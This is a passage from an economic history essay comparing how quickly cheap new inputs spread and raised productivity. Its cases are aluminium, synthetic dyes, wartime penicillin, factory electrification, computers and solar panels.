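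Cheap aluminium had no ready market like the one dyers provided for cheap indigo. A factory that worked with iron, copper or tin had furnaces, tools and designs suited to those metals, so it couldn't simply switch to aluminium. At first aluminium wasn't even available in basic shapes, and the Pittsburgh Reduction Company had to install its own machinery and hire specialists to turn ingots into sheet, plate and wire.

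Electrical wire was one of the first large markets for aluminium. An aluminium wire weighs about half as much as a copper wire that carries current equally well, so it can compete even when a pound of aluminium costs almost twice as much as a pound of copper. Plunkert notes that American producers held their prices low and steady in the early 1900s to win this market. Producers also needed a great deal of cheap electricity. The Pittsburgh Reduction Company secured hydropower at Niagara Falls in 1893, opened plants there in 1895 and 1896, and added a third with its own power station in 1906.

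Other uses needed a stronger metal, because pure aluminium is soft. In 1906 the German metallurgist Alfred Wilm found that aluminium alloyed with a little copper and magnesium hardened over several days after heating and quenching. Aircraft designers adopted such alloys. Wartime demand for aeroplanes and munitions more than tripled the price of aluminium between 1914 and 1916. Car makers became important buyers in the 1920s. In 1939 the American aviation industry used twice as much aluminium as in 1937, its previous peak. Builders began to use large amounts only after 1945, and the first American all-aluminium beer can appeared in 1959.

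Mass use is harder to date for aluminium than for a dye because aluminium had no fixed group of users whom historians could count as they switched to it. The lags in the table are therefore based on the first industries to use aluminium in large quantities.

| | Time to a competitive or much lower price | Time to mass use |
|---|---|---|
| Alizarin, from the 1868 synthesis | A few years | About 5 to 15 years |
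| Indigo, from the 1880 synthesis | 17 years | 22 to 26 years |
| Indigo, from the 1897 launch | Cheaper from the start | 5 to 9 years |
| Aluminium, from the 1886 process | 9 to 11 years | About 35 years for cars, 60 for building and 73 for drinks cans |

Synthetic indigo took longer than aluminium to become cheap because its chemistry was harder. It then took over most of the indigo market in less than a decade, and even its modest price advantage was enough to ruin the plantations. Aluminium sold for less than a tenth of its 1887 price for a quarter of a century before car makers bought it in quantity, because engineers still had decades of work to do on alloys, tools and designs. The size of a price fall is thus a poor guide to the speed of adoption.

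### Why national output barely changed

Spending on dyes and aluminium was too small for either to change national output much. Gardner estimated in the 1915 collection *The British Coal-Tar Industry* that Britain used about £2 million of synthetic dyes a year in industries whose products were worth at least £220 million. By the cost-share rule, free dyes would have made those products at most 0.9 percent cheaper. The saving would have been less than 0.1 percent of British national output, which was roughly £2.5 billion.

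For aluminium, the rule gives a saving of practically zero, because hardly anyone bought the metal before its price fell. The benefit had to come from new uses, which were also small. At 33 cents a pound, the five million pounds made in 1900 cost $1.65 million, less than 0.01 percent of American output of about $20 billion. Even if every pound had been worth the old price of $8 to its buyer, the total benefit would have been $38 million, or about 0.2 percent of output. The true figure was much lower, since most buyers would have paid far less than $8. The metal became more valuable to the economy later, as designers found products that depended on it.

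German dye makers made large profits in the meantime. Gardner reports that the six largest firms paid average dividends of more than 20 percent on nominal capital of about £8 million, though they had invested far more than that, so their true rate of return was lower.

A country could depend on an input even if it made up only a small share of costs. British factories never held more than a few months' supply of dyes. When war stopped deliveries from Germany, a shortage of dyes worth £2 million threatened industries worth more than a hundred times as much. Private firms couldn't replace the supply quickly enough, so the government helped set up a new manufacturer, British Dyes Ltd.

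## Penicillin, 1941–1950

Penicillin, a substance from mould that kills many disease-causing bacteria, is probably the best historical evidence that a cheap new input can reach most of its users within a few years. In 1941 the United States had too little to treat a single case, according to *Certification of Antibiotics* (1956) by Henry Welch, who ran the antibiotics division of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which tested the drug. By June 1945 the country had enough for the armed forces and a large civilian demand. Doctors had wanted penicillin long before anyone could make enough of it, whereas aluminium makers spent decades finding users for their metal.

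### From a laboratory dish to six patients

In 1928 the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould on a dish in his London laboratory had killed the bacteria around it. The active substance was unstable, and his assistants could not purify it. Fleming tried it on a few infections, but wrote in 1940 that "the trouble of making it seemed not worthwhile". Costello quotes this remark in *Patents in the Antibiotic Industry* (1966) as evidence that production was the main obstacle from the beginning.

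Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford began working on penicillin in 1939. They learned to extract the drug, and in 1940 they showed that it protected mice from deadly infections. To get enough for people, they grew the mould in baths, bedpans and milk churns and processed up to 500 litres of broth a week. In February 1941 they treated Albert Alexander, a policeman with severe abscesses. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, he improved within days, but the drug ran out and he died. MIT Technology Review (1999) reports that by that summer the team had collected enough for only six patients. Turning Fleming's discovery into a working drug cost about $75,000, by Costello's estimate, and making it in quantity cost far more.

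### Deep tanks and better moulds

In July 1941 Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley took the mould to the United States. They soon reached a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, where chemists had been looking for uses for corn steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch. Feeding it to the mould raised the penicillin yield about tenfold.

The Oxford mould grew only on the surface of the broth, so making more penicillin required more shallow vessels, which workers had to fill, seed and harvest separately. In a deep tank, the mould grows throughout the liquid if workers keep stirring it and pumping in sterile air, but the Oxford strain made only traces of penicillin this way. The Peoria staff tested moulds from around the world and found the most productive one on a cantaloupe from a local market. Other laboratories then used X-rays and ultraviolet light to create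 mutants that yielded even more. Until 1943, it took about 210 litres of broth to make a million units of penicillin, roughly what doctors then used for one severe case of blood poisoning. By 1945, according to Costello, it took half a litre.

Manufacturers still had to make the process work on a large scale. Stray bacteria could destroy all the penicillin in a batch within three hours, the air pumped into the tanks made the broth foam, and purification could lose two-thirds of the product. Some companies had useful experience, including Pfizer, which already grew mould in tanks to make citric acid. The Chemical Engineer's *Pfizer's Penicillin Pioneers* describes how the company's chemists had learned to aerate and stir the mixture. Pfizer also saved time by converting an old ice factory in Brooklyn. The plant opened in March 1944 with 14 tanks, each holding 9,000 gallons, according to National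 Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy*.

American plants made 100 billion units of penicillin in May 1944, 250 times as many as in May 1943, Time's *Science* section reported that summer. Output had doubled every six or seven weeks. The table shows annual output and the price of 100,000 units.

| Year | US output (billion units) | Price per 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|
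| 1943 | 21 | $20 |
| 1944 | 1,663 | about $3.50 |
| 1945 | 6,800 | no figure |
| 1946 | no figure | $0.55 |
| 1947 | no figure | $0.30 |
| 1949 | 133,229 | under $0.10 |
| 1955 | no figure | under $0.02 |

The output figures and the 1943 and 1949 prices come from the American Chemical Society. The 1944 price is calculated from Time's figure of $35 per million units. The 1946 price comes from the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin*, the 1947 price from Costello, and the 1955 price from Welch. The prices are not fully comparable because they come from different buyers. The 1943 price of $20 was the most the Army paid, and Welch's estimate that the 1943 output was worth $3 million implies an average of about $14. Even from $14, the price had fallen by 96 percent by 1946.

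### Competition after the war

Costello attributes much of the later fall in price to weak patents. Nobody could patent penicillin itself, and the Department of Agriculture licensed its patents on deep-tank production for free. Any company could enter the market, and several that had chosen the surface method left because they could not compete.

Streptomycin, an antibiotic that went on sale in 1946, also fell steeply in price. Its manufacturers could draw on what they had learned from penicillin, and eight companies held licences to make it. On Welch's figures, a pound was worth about $2,900 in 1946 and $81 in 1954. But the patented "broad-spectrum" antibiotics, which work against a wider range of bacteria, rose from $328 a pound in 1953 to $341 in 1954, even though output increased. Costello argues that their makers used patents and collusion to suppress competition. Patents had also kept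 up the prices of yarn and aluminium.

### What the wartime government did

American companies were not eager to build penicillin plants in 1941, when only a handful of patients had received the drug. The federal Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) brought four of them together that October and again in December, after the United States had entered the war. At the December meeting, news of the corn steep liquor results persuaded George Merck, head of the drug company Merck, that industry could make a kilogram for Florey's trials. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, describe the Second World War as the first American emergency in which mobilising science was a major part of the government's response.

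The War Production Board, which controlled scarce industrial supplies, took charge of expanding penicillin output in 1943. It examined more than 175 companies, chose 21 and gave them top priority for building materials and equipment. It also decided who received the drug. A company could therefore build a plant knowing that it would get steel and that the armed forces would need its penicillin. By mid-1944 the plants had cost about $20 million, according to Time.

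Accounts of the programme differ on how willingly the companies cooperated. The biographical article *Alexander Fleming* credits an unprecedented free exchange of technical information with speeding up manufacturing. Costello, using government records, shows that cooperation was harder to secure for research on making penicillin from simpler chemicals. Companies could hope to patent such a synthesis, and as late as August 1943 an official complained that only Merck and Squibb had formally agreed to share results. The OSRD then offered contracts that gave it a say over patents and gave companies access to what others had found. Companies had reason to sign, because the War Production Board could refuse them supplies.

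Costello blames this pursuit of patents for much of the delay between December 1941, when the companies first saw the deep-tank patent application, and June 1944, when civilian hospitals could first buy limited amounts. But Merck also had a sound commercial reason to try synthesis. Synthetic vitamin B had ruined the business of extracting the vitamin from natural sources, just as synthetic indigo had ruined the plantations. Nobody could know in 1942 that fermentation would remain cheaper than synthesis. The companies also needed time to find good strains and learn to run the tanks, so patents can explain only part of the two-and-a-half-year delay.

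Britain needed penicillin as urgently as the United States did but expanded production more slowly. *Innovators, deep fermentation and antibiotics* (2011) argues that British industry had neither the will nor the competence to expand quickly, whereas *Alexander Fleming* points to air raids and shortages of workers and materials. British pharmacies began selling penicillin on prescription in June 1946, 15 months after American ones. By January 1947, British plants were making 225 billion units a month, enough to fill all prescriptions and leave 85 billion for export (Hansard 1947). American plants had averaged more than twice that total monthly output in 1945.

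Germany occupied the Netherlands for most of the war, but researchers there developed their own production methods and brought penicillin to market in 1946 (Gaynes, 2017, *The Discovery of Penicillin*). The drug would therefore probably have reached patients without the American programme. The programme's main achievement was to make huge quantities available at least a year earlier, in time for the Normandy landings in June 1944.

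### Deaths before and after the new drugs

Doctors soon found that penicillin worked against many infections, but its effect on national death rates is hard to isolate because it arrived during World War II, a few years after the sulfa drugs, which treated some of the same diseases. Sulfa drugs were synthetic chemicals developed by the German dye industry in the 1930s, and their effect on death rates is easier to isolate.

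Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith (2010), in *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality*, tested whether the trend in American death rates changed when sulfa drugs came into use. They also used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in deaths from diseases the drugs could treat with the change for diseases they could not. If better food or housing lowers both death rates equally, the comparison removes that effect.

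| Cause of death | Estimated fall due to sulfa drugs, 1937–43 |
|---|---|
| Childbirth and pregnancy | 24 to 36 percent |
| Pneumonia | 17 to 32 percent |
| Scarlet fever | 52 to 65 percent |

About 11,000 American women died from causes linked to pregnancy or childbirth in 1937, so the first estimate corresponds to roughly 2,600 to 3,900 fewer deaths a year. The method would still overstate the drugs' effect if something else reduced deaths only from the diseases they treat. Better care during labour, for example, would lower maternal deaths without affecting tuberculosis.

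Sulfa drugs produced these gains within six years, mostly before the United States entered the war. Chemical companies could make them with familiar methods, so production needed no emergency programme. Doctors adopted both kinds of drug quickly, which suggests that the war sped up penicillin's spread mainly by solving the production problem.

Penicillin was clearly better for treating syphilis than the long courses of toxic arsenic compounds that doctors had used before. By 1944 it was the main treatment for the disease in the British and American forces. Reported cases of early syphilis in the United States fell by more than 90 percent in the ten years after 1946. Penicillin was only part of the reason, since soldiers were also returning to civilian life and health departments were running large testing campaigns. Deaths from syphilis had also begun to fall before penicillin was available.

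### Why users could adopt it at once

Most doctors in rich countries could substitute penicillin for earlier treatments with little change to how they worked. They already diagnosed infections, gave injections and wrote prescriptions, and hospitals did not have to change their buildings or organisation. The drug also worked within days, so a doctor could see the benefit in the first few patients.

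Rationing helped doctors learn to use penicillin. Chester Keefer, a Boston physician who controlled the civilian supply, released it only when other treatments had failed and collected detailed reports on the results. Testing did not delay deliveries much. From September 1943 the FDA checked every batch for strength and safety, at first with six technicians and homemade equipment. Congress made these checks compulsory in 1945, and Welch put their average cost over the next ten years at 0.07 cents per daily dose.

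Demand grew as quickly as the factories could meet it. In January 1944 officials predicted that supply would meet all needs by June, but doctors kept finding new uses. Falling prices also made less efficient forms of the drug practical, such as tablets, which patients could take at home. Stomach acid destroys much of the penicillin in a tablet, and Costello calculates that patients therefore needed five times the injected dose. At the 1947 price, a day's treatment of 1.6 million units cost $4.80 by injection, and the equivalent in tablets would have cost $24. At the 1955 price, the penicillin in those tablets would have cost less than $1.60.

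### Civilians and poor countries

Most civilians had to wait until the armed forces had enough. HistoryNet reports that the Army received 85 percent of American output by 1944. The government lifted its restrictions in March 1945, four years after Oxford's first patient and more than 16 years after Fleming's discovery. Rapid progress began only once a team knew how to extract the drug and had seen it work in people.

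High prices limited access for a few more years. In 1944 a million units of penicillin cost $35, about three-quarters of a week's pay for an American factory worker. By 1949 a million units cost less than an hour's pay, not counting the doctor's fee or the pharmacy's markup.

Poor countries waited longer for penicillin. For some time after the war, 20 American manufacturers made nearly all of the world's supply, so most countries had to import it and pay in scarce foreign currency. Many rural areas also had no clinic and nobody trained to give injections, which made the drug much harder to deliver in a Haitian village than in a Boston hospital. Mass campaigns against yaws, a disfiguring tropical infection that a single injection of long-acting penicillin can cure, began only around 1950.

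### Large gains, small sales

Penicillin had no visible effect on total output in the 1940s or 1950s. Welch valued all the antibiotics that American companies made in 1954 at about $272 million, or 0.07 percent of US GDP. Sales could shrink even as treatment spread. Between 1951 and 1953, penicillin output rose by 19 percent, but its value fell from $137 million to $58 million.

The apparent size of the gain depends heavily on the price used to measure it. At less than 10 cents per 100,000 units, the penicillin that American plants made in 1949 cost at most $133 million, or 0.05 percent of GDP. At the 1943 price of $20, it would have cost $26.6 billion, about a tenth of GDP. The larger figure overstates what most of the drug was worth, since few people would have paid the 1943 price to cure a minor infection, though a patient dying of blood poisoning would have paid far more.

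GDP leaves out the value of being alive and healthy, and it can fall when a cheap injection replaces weeks of hospital care. Economists who try to value longer lives estimate that Americans gained about as much from them over the twentieth century as from growth in the rest of the economy. Antibiotics account for only part of that gain, since clean water, vaccines and other medical advances also contributed.

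Better health can raise incomes too, but slowly. A child who survived pneumonia in 1945 would not have started work until the 1960s. Clarke and co-authors studied Americans who were infants when sulfa drugs arrived. The drugs could prevent lasting damage from an infection within days, but the researchers found that the economic benefit of a healthier start depended on the opportunities people had as adults. They point to cultural and institutional barriers to women's work.

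## Electric motors and computers

Most doctors could use penicillin as soon as they could get it, but factories and offices took decades to gain much from electric motors and computers, even though electricity and computing became cheap early. Economists call both general-purpose technologies, because almost every industry can use them and users keep finding new applications.

In 1990, economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts how the economic historian Paul David responded that year in a short article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He argued that the gains from the dynamo, or electric generator, had been similarly delayed. American power stations began selling electricity in the 1880s, but factory productivity surged only in the 1920s.

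### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes how one steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines in a typical factory of the 1880s. The engine turned line shafts, iron or steel rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected them to shorter shafts, and more belts ran down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The overhead shafts and belts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. When a line shaft broke, a whole room stopped work.

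Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling it. They replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but its workrooms did not change. A shoe factory in Maine still ran this way in 1962.

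During the 1890s some firms moved to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for a group of related machines. General Electric used 43 motors at its works in Schenectady, New York. With group drive, one department could work overtime while the others were idle, and architects could put workshops in separate wings. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent.

The last step was unit drive, with a motor on each machine. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines, because it needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Each machine's motor had to cover that machine's peak load, whereas a motor shared by a group had to cover only the group's average load plus a margin. But unit drive removed the overhead shafts. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer travelled back and forth.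 Overhead cranes could also lift heavy pieces anywhere in the building. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into its existing space.

In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. The firms that spoke at engineering meetings were enthusiasts, so the average gain was probably smaller, but it could still easily exceed the saving on energy. Energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so by the cost-share rule, free power would have made factory goods at most 3 percent cheaper. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

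### Cheap power before high productivity

American households paid an average of about 16 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1902, 7.5 cents in 1917 and 6 cents in 1930, according to official statistics. Adjusted for inflation, the price had fallen by roughly two-thirds by 1917 and 80 percent by 1930. Factories paid less than households, and many generated their own electricity.

The table uses Devine's figures for American manufacturing. The first column gives electric motors' share of the capacity for driving machinery, and the other two are indices set to 100 in 1879.

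| Year | Electric share | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3 percent | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5 percent | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25 percent | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53 percent | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78 percent | 322 | 75 |

Motors thus took about 35 years to provide half of factory power. Between 1899 and 1919, while motors were quickly replacing steam engines, output per hour rose by only 28 percent. It rose by 72 percent in the next ten years. Capital had been getting less productive for decades, and that trend also reversed.

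Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 0.2 percent a year between 1909 and 1919 and by 5.3 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003). Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. A few lucky inventions would have produced more uneven growth across industries, so David and Wright looked for causes that affected nearly all factories at once.

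Unit drive fits that description, though nobody collected national figures on how many factories used it. Devine infers that it became the most common form of electric drive only after the First World War, based on engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of power companies. In 1926, a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many purposes.

### Why factory owners waited

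Owners who wanted unit drive at first had trouble buying suitable machines, because toolmakers had always designed for belts and pulleys. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30 percent of their models to unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described motors built into machine tools as only a trend.

Power companies also needed time to build large stations and transmission lines. In 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 utilities supplied the power for 57 percent. Steam turbines had made big power stations much cheaper to run than small ones, and alternating current could carry their output over long distances. David and Wright explain that utilities largely escaped control by town governments and came under state regulation, which helped them attract investment and build regional networks. Utility rates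 fell substantially in real terms starting around 1914–17.

Above all, most factories already had a working power system, and replacing it early did not pay. In an invented example, suppose an old steam-driven plant can make an article for 90 cents in wages, materials and fuel. A new electric plant could make it for 75 cents, plus 20 cents to cover the cost of building the plant. The owner of the old plant has already paid for the building and shafts, so it makes sense to continue at 90 cents rather than switch to 95. Someone building a new factory would choose electricity, because a new steam plant would cost 110 cents an article. The old plant therefore keeps running until it wears out or electric power gets cheaper.

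Labour and investment conditions favoured electrification in the 1920s. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and hourly industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than ten years before. Employers therefore had a strong reason to economise on labour and keep experienced workers. Investment was high, so many firms were already building new plants. David and Wright attribute the boom to this combination, and suggest that the war may have postponed some of the reorganisation that followed it.

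### Tests in individual factories and counties

National figures cannot separate the effect of motors from that of scarce labour. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron 2025) therefore uses reports on individual manufacturers in North Carolina. The main sample follows 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926, when the share using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent. Well-run mills might have been both more productive and quicker to electrify, so Damron compared each mill with itself before and after it electrified, adjusting for changes at other mills in the same years.

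Electrification raised output per worker by about 10 percent and total factor productivity by 9 percent. Electrified mills used more power and more spindles per worker, but this explains little of the gain. They did not run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth. Damron concludes that rearranging the machinery was important, although the reports do not describe the layouts directly.

Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills without it, while mills that combined electricity with steam or water power produced only about 1 percent more. This fits David's view that old equipment limited the gains. But the comparison is weaker than the main one because it does not control for lasting differences between mills, such as the quality of their managers.

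The pattern of adoption also fits the example of the old plant. Steam-powered mills, which could save fuel, switched sooner than water-powered ones. After 1915, new mills overwhelmingly started with electricity. Of the 136 that entered the industry after 1919, only 19 did not use it, and some of those had bought old factories or were in towns where no mill had electricity. In other industries, factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify than those more than 70 km away.

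After electrification, the best-paid men and women in the cotton mills earned 3 to 5 percent more, while the lowest-paid earned no more than before. Across North Carolina's other industries, electrified factories paid workers more on average but spent a smaller share of their revenue on wages.

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020), a study of large American cities, challenges the idea that productivity gains from electricity had to take decades. Power was hard to transmit far in the early years, so industries that had always needed a lot of it should have gained most from electricity, but mainly in counties near a hydroelectric plant. The researchers tested whether the productivity gap between these industries and others widened more within 70 km of a plant than elsewhere. This comparison removes the effect of anything that helps all industries in a county,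 such as a good harbour, and of any invention that helps one industry everywhere.

By 1920, productivity in an industry that used a lot of power had grown about 10 percent more near hydroelectric plants than elsewhere, relative to an industry that used less. This gap had begun to widen by 1900. Factories near the plants also soon bought more equipment and changed their mix of workers. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, they found the familiar long delay. They conclude that electricity raised productivity quickly where it was cheap, and that for most potential users the early benefits barely exceeded the costs.

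Their result for 1900 is harder to attribute to motors than the later results, because motors provided less than 5 percent of factory power nationally in 1899. The share near hydroelectric plants was presumably higher, but the researchers had direct figures on electricity use by city and industry only for 1920.

Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, find that growth in output per worker sped up as electricity spread in the United States, Britain and Japan, but not in Germany. German growth of 2.8 percent a year in 1925–38 was about the same as in 1902–13, and did not make up for wartime losses. They also date the start of the American acceleration to about 1906, which makes the break after 1919 look less abrupt.

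The Japanese figures conflict. In the estimates David and Wright prefer, total factor productivity grew fastest in the 1920s, at 4.3 percent a year. But Ristuccia and Solomou find that output per worker grew only 0.4 percent a year between 1916 and 1927, and 3.1 percent a year between 1927 and 1938.

### The falling cost of a calculation

The price of computing has fallen much further than the price of power. In 2007 the economist William Nordhaus compared calculation by hand with mechanical calculators and successive generations of computers. He found that performance relative to cost had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on whether cost was measured in money or hours of work, and on other choices. Progress sped up sharply around the Second World War. Nordhaus measured the machines' performance rather than their components, and found that prices had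 fallen considerably faster than official statistics indicated.

American productivity growth slowed while computers were spreading. Output per hour grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2 percent a year between 1979 and 1997 (*Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, Issues in Science and Technology). In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Kishtainy 2025, *A New Industrial Revolution?*). Economists have called this puzzle the Solow paradox ever since.

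Productivity growth recovered soon afterwards. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 2000 that information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the pickup in growth between the first and second halves of the 1990s. They counted both the use of computers and the growing efficiency of the firms that made them. Their later estimates, with David Byrne, cover a longer period of American business outside farming.

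| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Part due to information technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–95 | 1.6 percent | 0.8 points |
| 1995–2004 | 3.1 percent | 1.5 points |
| 2004–12 | 1.6 percent | 0.6 points |

Productivity growth took about 24 years to pick up after Intel sold the first microprocessor in 1971. By then nearly half of American workers used a computer at work. The faster growth lasted less than ten years, and growth then fell back to its old rate just as smartphones and fast internet were reaching most people.

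On these estimates, computers already accounted for half of a low growth rate before 1995. Something else must have been holding productivity back since the early 1970s, so Solow's paradox arose partly because other sources of growth had weakened. Kishtainy mentions weak demand after the global financial crisis as one explanation for the second slowdown, and Robert Gordon's argument that inventors have already made the easiest discoveries as another. The crisis can't have started the slowdown, which began about three years earlier.

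### Information technology's steady share of output

Information technology has made up between about 3 and 4.5 percent of US value added ever since 1985, according to slides by Jones. Anyone who looked only at how much more computing people use would expect a far larger share. But an input's share of output depends on spending:

share = price × quantity / total spending

If the price of computing falls by 20 percent a year and total spending in the economy grows by 5 percent, the quantity of computing has to grow by 31 percent a year to keep computing's share of spending constant. After forty years at these rates, people use 53,000 times as much computing at one 7,500th of the price. Their spending on it has grown sevenfold, the same as their spending on everything else.

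Jones attributes the steady share to rapid price declines and weak links. If σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below one and people use computers only for the same tasks, the share should shrink as the price falls. New uses push it back up. An office that bought a computer for payroll later used one for letters, then for email and video calls. The share would also stay constant if σ were equal to one and nobody found new uses, so a steady share alone doesn't prove that weak links are responsible.

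In the formulas for free tasks, an input's share of spending shrinks as its price falls, so further price cuts soon save little. But if computing keeps a 4 percent share of spending and its price falls by 20 percent a year, it lowers average costs by about 0.8 percent a year for as long as both trends continue. The actual saving has been smaller, because spending on information technology also covers software and services, which get cheaper much more slowly than chips. Some forecasts of growth from AI are nevertheless calibrated on the computer sector.

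### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may also be a measurement error. Statisticians record a firm's purchase of a computer as an investment, but they usually record only wages when its staff spend six months learning the software and changing how they handle orders, even though the firm will benefit from the new methods for years. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed how this can make productivity growth look too low at first and too high later, a pattern they called the productivity J-curve.

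A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It assigns five of them to redesign the work around a new computer system, so output drops to 95 units and measured productivity falls by 5 percent. The next year all 100 work in production again, and the new methods let each make 10 percent more than before the redesign. Output reaches 110 units, so measured productivity rises by 16 percent, although the methods improved by only 10 percent. If statisticians had counted the redesign as an investment worth five units, they would have recorded no fall in productivity in the first year and a rise of 10 percent in the second.

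In a whole economy, firms start and finish such projects at different times. A simplified formula gives the result:

measured growth ≈ true growth + *n* × *g*ₙ − *i* × (*g*ᵢ − *g*)

"Growth" here means growth of total factor productivity. Unmeasured investment is a share *i* of total output and grows at rate *g*ᵢ, while measured output grows at rate *g*. Firms earn a share *n* of income from the methods and skills they have built up, and the stock of those methods and skills grows at rate *g*ₙ.

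Early on, the last term dominates. If unmeasured investment is 2 percent of output and grows by 20 percent a year while measured output grows by 2 percent, it takes 0.36 percentage points off measured growth. Later the investment levels off, but the accumulated stock is large and still growing. If that stock earns 5 percent of income and grows by 8 percent a year, it adds 0.4 percentage points to measured growth.

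Brynjolfsson and co-authors estimated that counting hidden investment related to computers and software would put American total factor productivity 15.9 percent above its official level at the end of 2017. They inferred the size of this investment largely from firms' stock market values. A firm can also be worth more than its equipment because investors expect it to face little competition, so the estimate may be too high.

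Correcting the statistics would not have given anyone more goods. In the example, customers still received only 95 units in the first year. Even if the J-curve fully explained the Solow paradox, consumers would still have waited years for the gains while firms reorganised.

### Small shares or slow managers

Some economists doubt that slow reorganisation is needed to explain these delays. A new input can't raise total output much while few people use it or spend much on it, however good their managers are. Steam is the clearest case. James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, but Kishtainy notes Crafts's finding that steam's gains came only after 1830, because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy. Crafts estimates that even at its peak, between 1850 and 1870, steam added only about 0.4 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker.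 Information technology contributed several times as much in 1995–2004, and sooner after its invention.

Computers were also a small part of the economy when Solow made his remark. Oliner and Sichel pointed out in 1994 that computers still made up only about 2 percent of American businesses' equipment and buildings. Even if each dollar invested in computers had earned 20 cents a year more than a dollar invested in other equipment, the average return on all equipment and buildings would have been only 0.4 cents per dollar higher, far too little to offset a productivity slowdown.

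The same reasoning explains why the boom from electricity started late, but not how large it was. Electric motors provided a quarter of factory power in 1909. If electrified factories produced 10 percent more per worker, as in North Carolina's cotton mills, national factory output per worker would have been only 2.5 percent higher after 26 years, too small a gain to notice in the statistics of the time.

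Between 1919 and 1929 the electric share rose by another 25 points, which on the same assumption adds 2.5 percent. Yet total factor productivity in manufacturing rose by about 68 percent, and Damron reports that earlier studies attribute between a quarter and a half of that growth to electrification. The cotton mills may have gained less than most factories, since output per worker rose by about 25 percent in the factories Damron could follow over time in other North Carolina industries. But even a 25 percent gain would add only about 6 percent nationally.

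Much of the remaining gain probably came from factories that already had motors and later reorganised around them. Records of whether a factory used electricity would not show this change. The rest must have come from other changes, such as assembly lines and the end of cheap immigrant labour. Both explanations of the delay are therefore partly right. Small shares kept the early gains out of the national figures, and the largest gains required new layouts that engineers were still working out in the 1920s.

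There is less evidence that managers were slow to see an opportunity. In North Carolina, a mill's size and existing source of power predicted how soon it would switch to electricity, as one would expect if owners were comparing costs. The mill's productivity before electrification did not predict the timing.

Britain's experience suggests that much of the time it took to electrify factories went into building power networks and working out how to use them. Before 1914, most of Britain relied on small local electricity suppliers. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board only in 1926, and the Board built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British factories were about as electrified as American ones, which David and Wright attribute to the advantage of adopting methods that another country had already developed.

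## Solar panels, 1976–2026

Solar power doesn't require its users to reorganize, since a panel with an inverter supplies the same alternating current as a coal plant. By contrast, a factory owner who bought electric motors in 1910 had to rearrange the whole building to get the full benefit. Yet solar panels supply only about a tenth of the world's electricity, even though they now cost less than 1 percent of what they did in 1976.

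### The learning curve

Bell Laboratories demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but the main price series starts in 1975. The table shows the price of panels per watt of capacity, in 2021 dollars and without installation, and the total capacity installed worldwide by each year. The figures come from Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023).

| Year | Price per watt | Total capacity (megawatts) |
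|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $115.28 | 0.54 |
| 1976 | $86.73 | 1.08 |
| 1980 | $31.88 | 8 |
| 1990 | $10.53 | 212 |
| 2000 | $5.66 | 1,103 |
| 2004 | $4.11 | 3,050 |
| 2008 | $4.15 | 14,725 |
| 2012 | $0.95 | 101,645 |
| 2016 | $0.58 | 296,112 |
| 2022 | $0.26 | 1,046,614 |

By the end of 2025 the price had fallen to about $0.09, according to the *International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics (ITRPV)* (2026), an annual survey by the German engineering association VDMA.

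These prices roughly follow a learning curve, in which each doubling of total output to date lowers the price by the same percentage. Engineers also call this Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who found the pattern in aircraft production in 1936. If the price is *P*₀ when total output is *Q*₀, then by the time output reaches *Q* the price is

*P* = *P*₀ × (*Q*/*Q*₀)^(−*b*)

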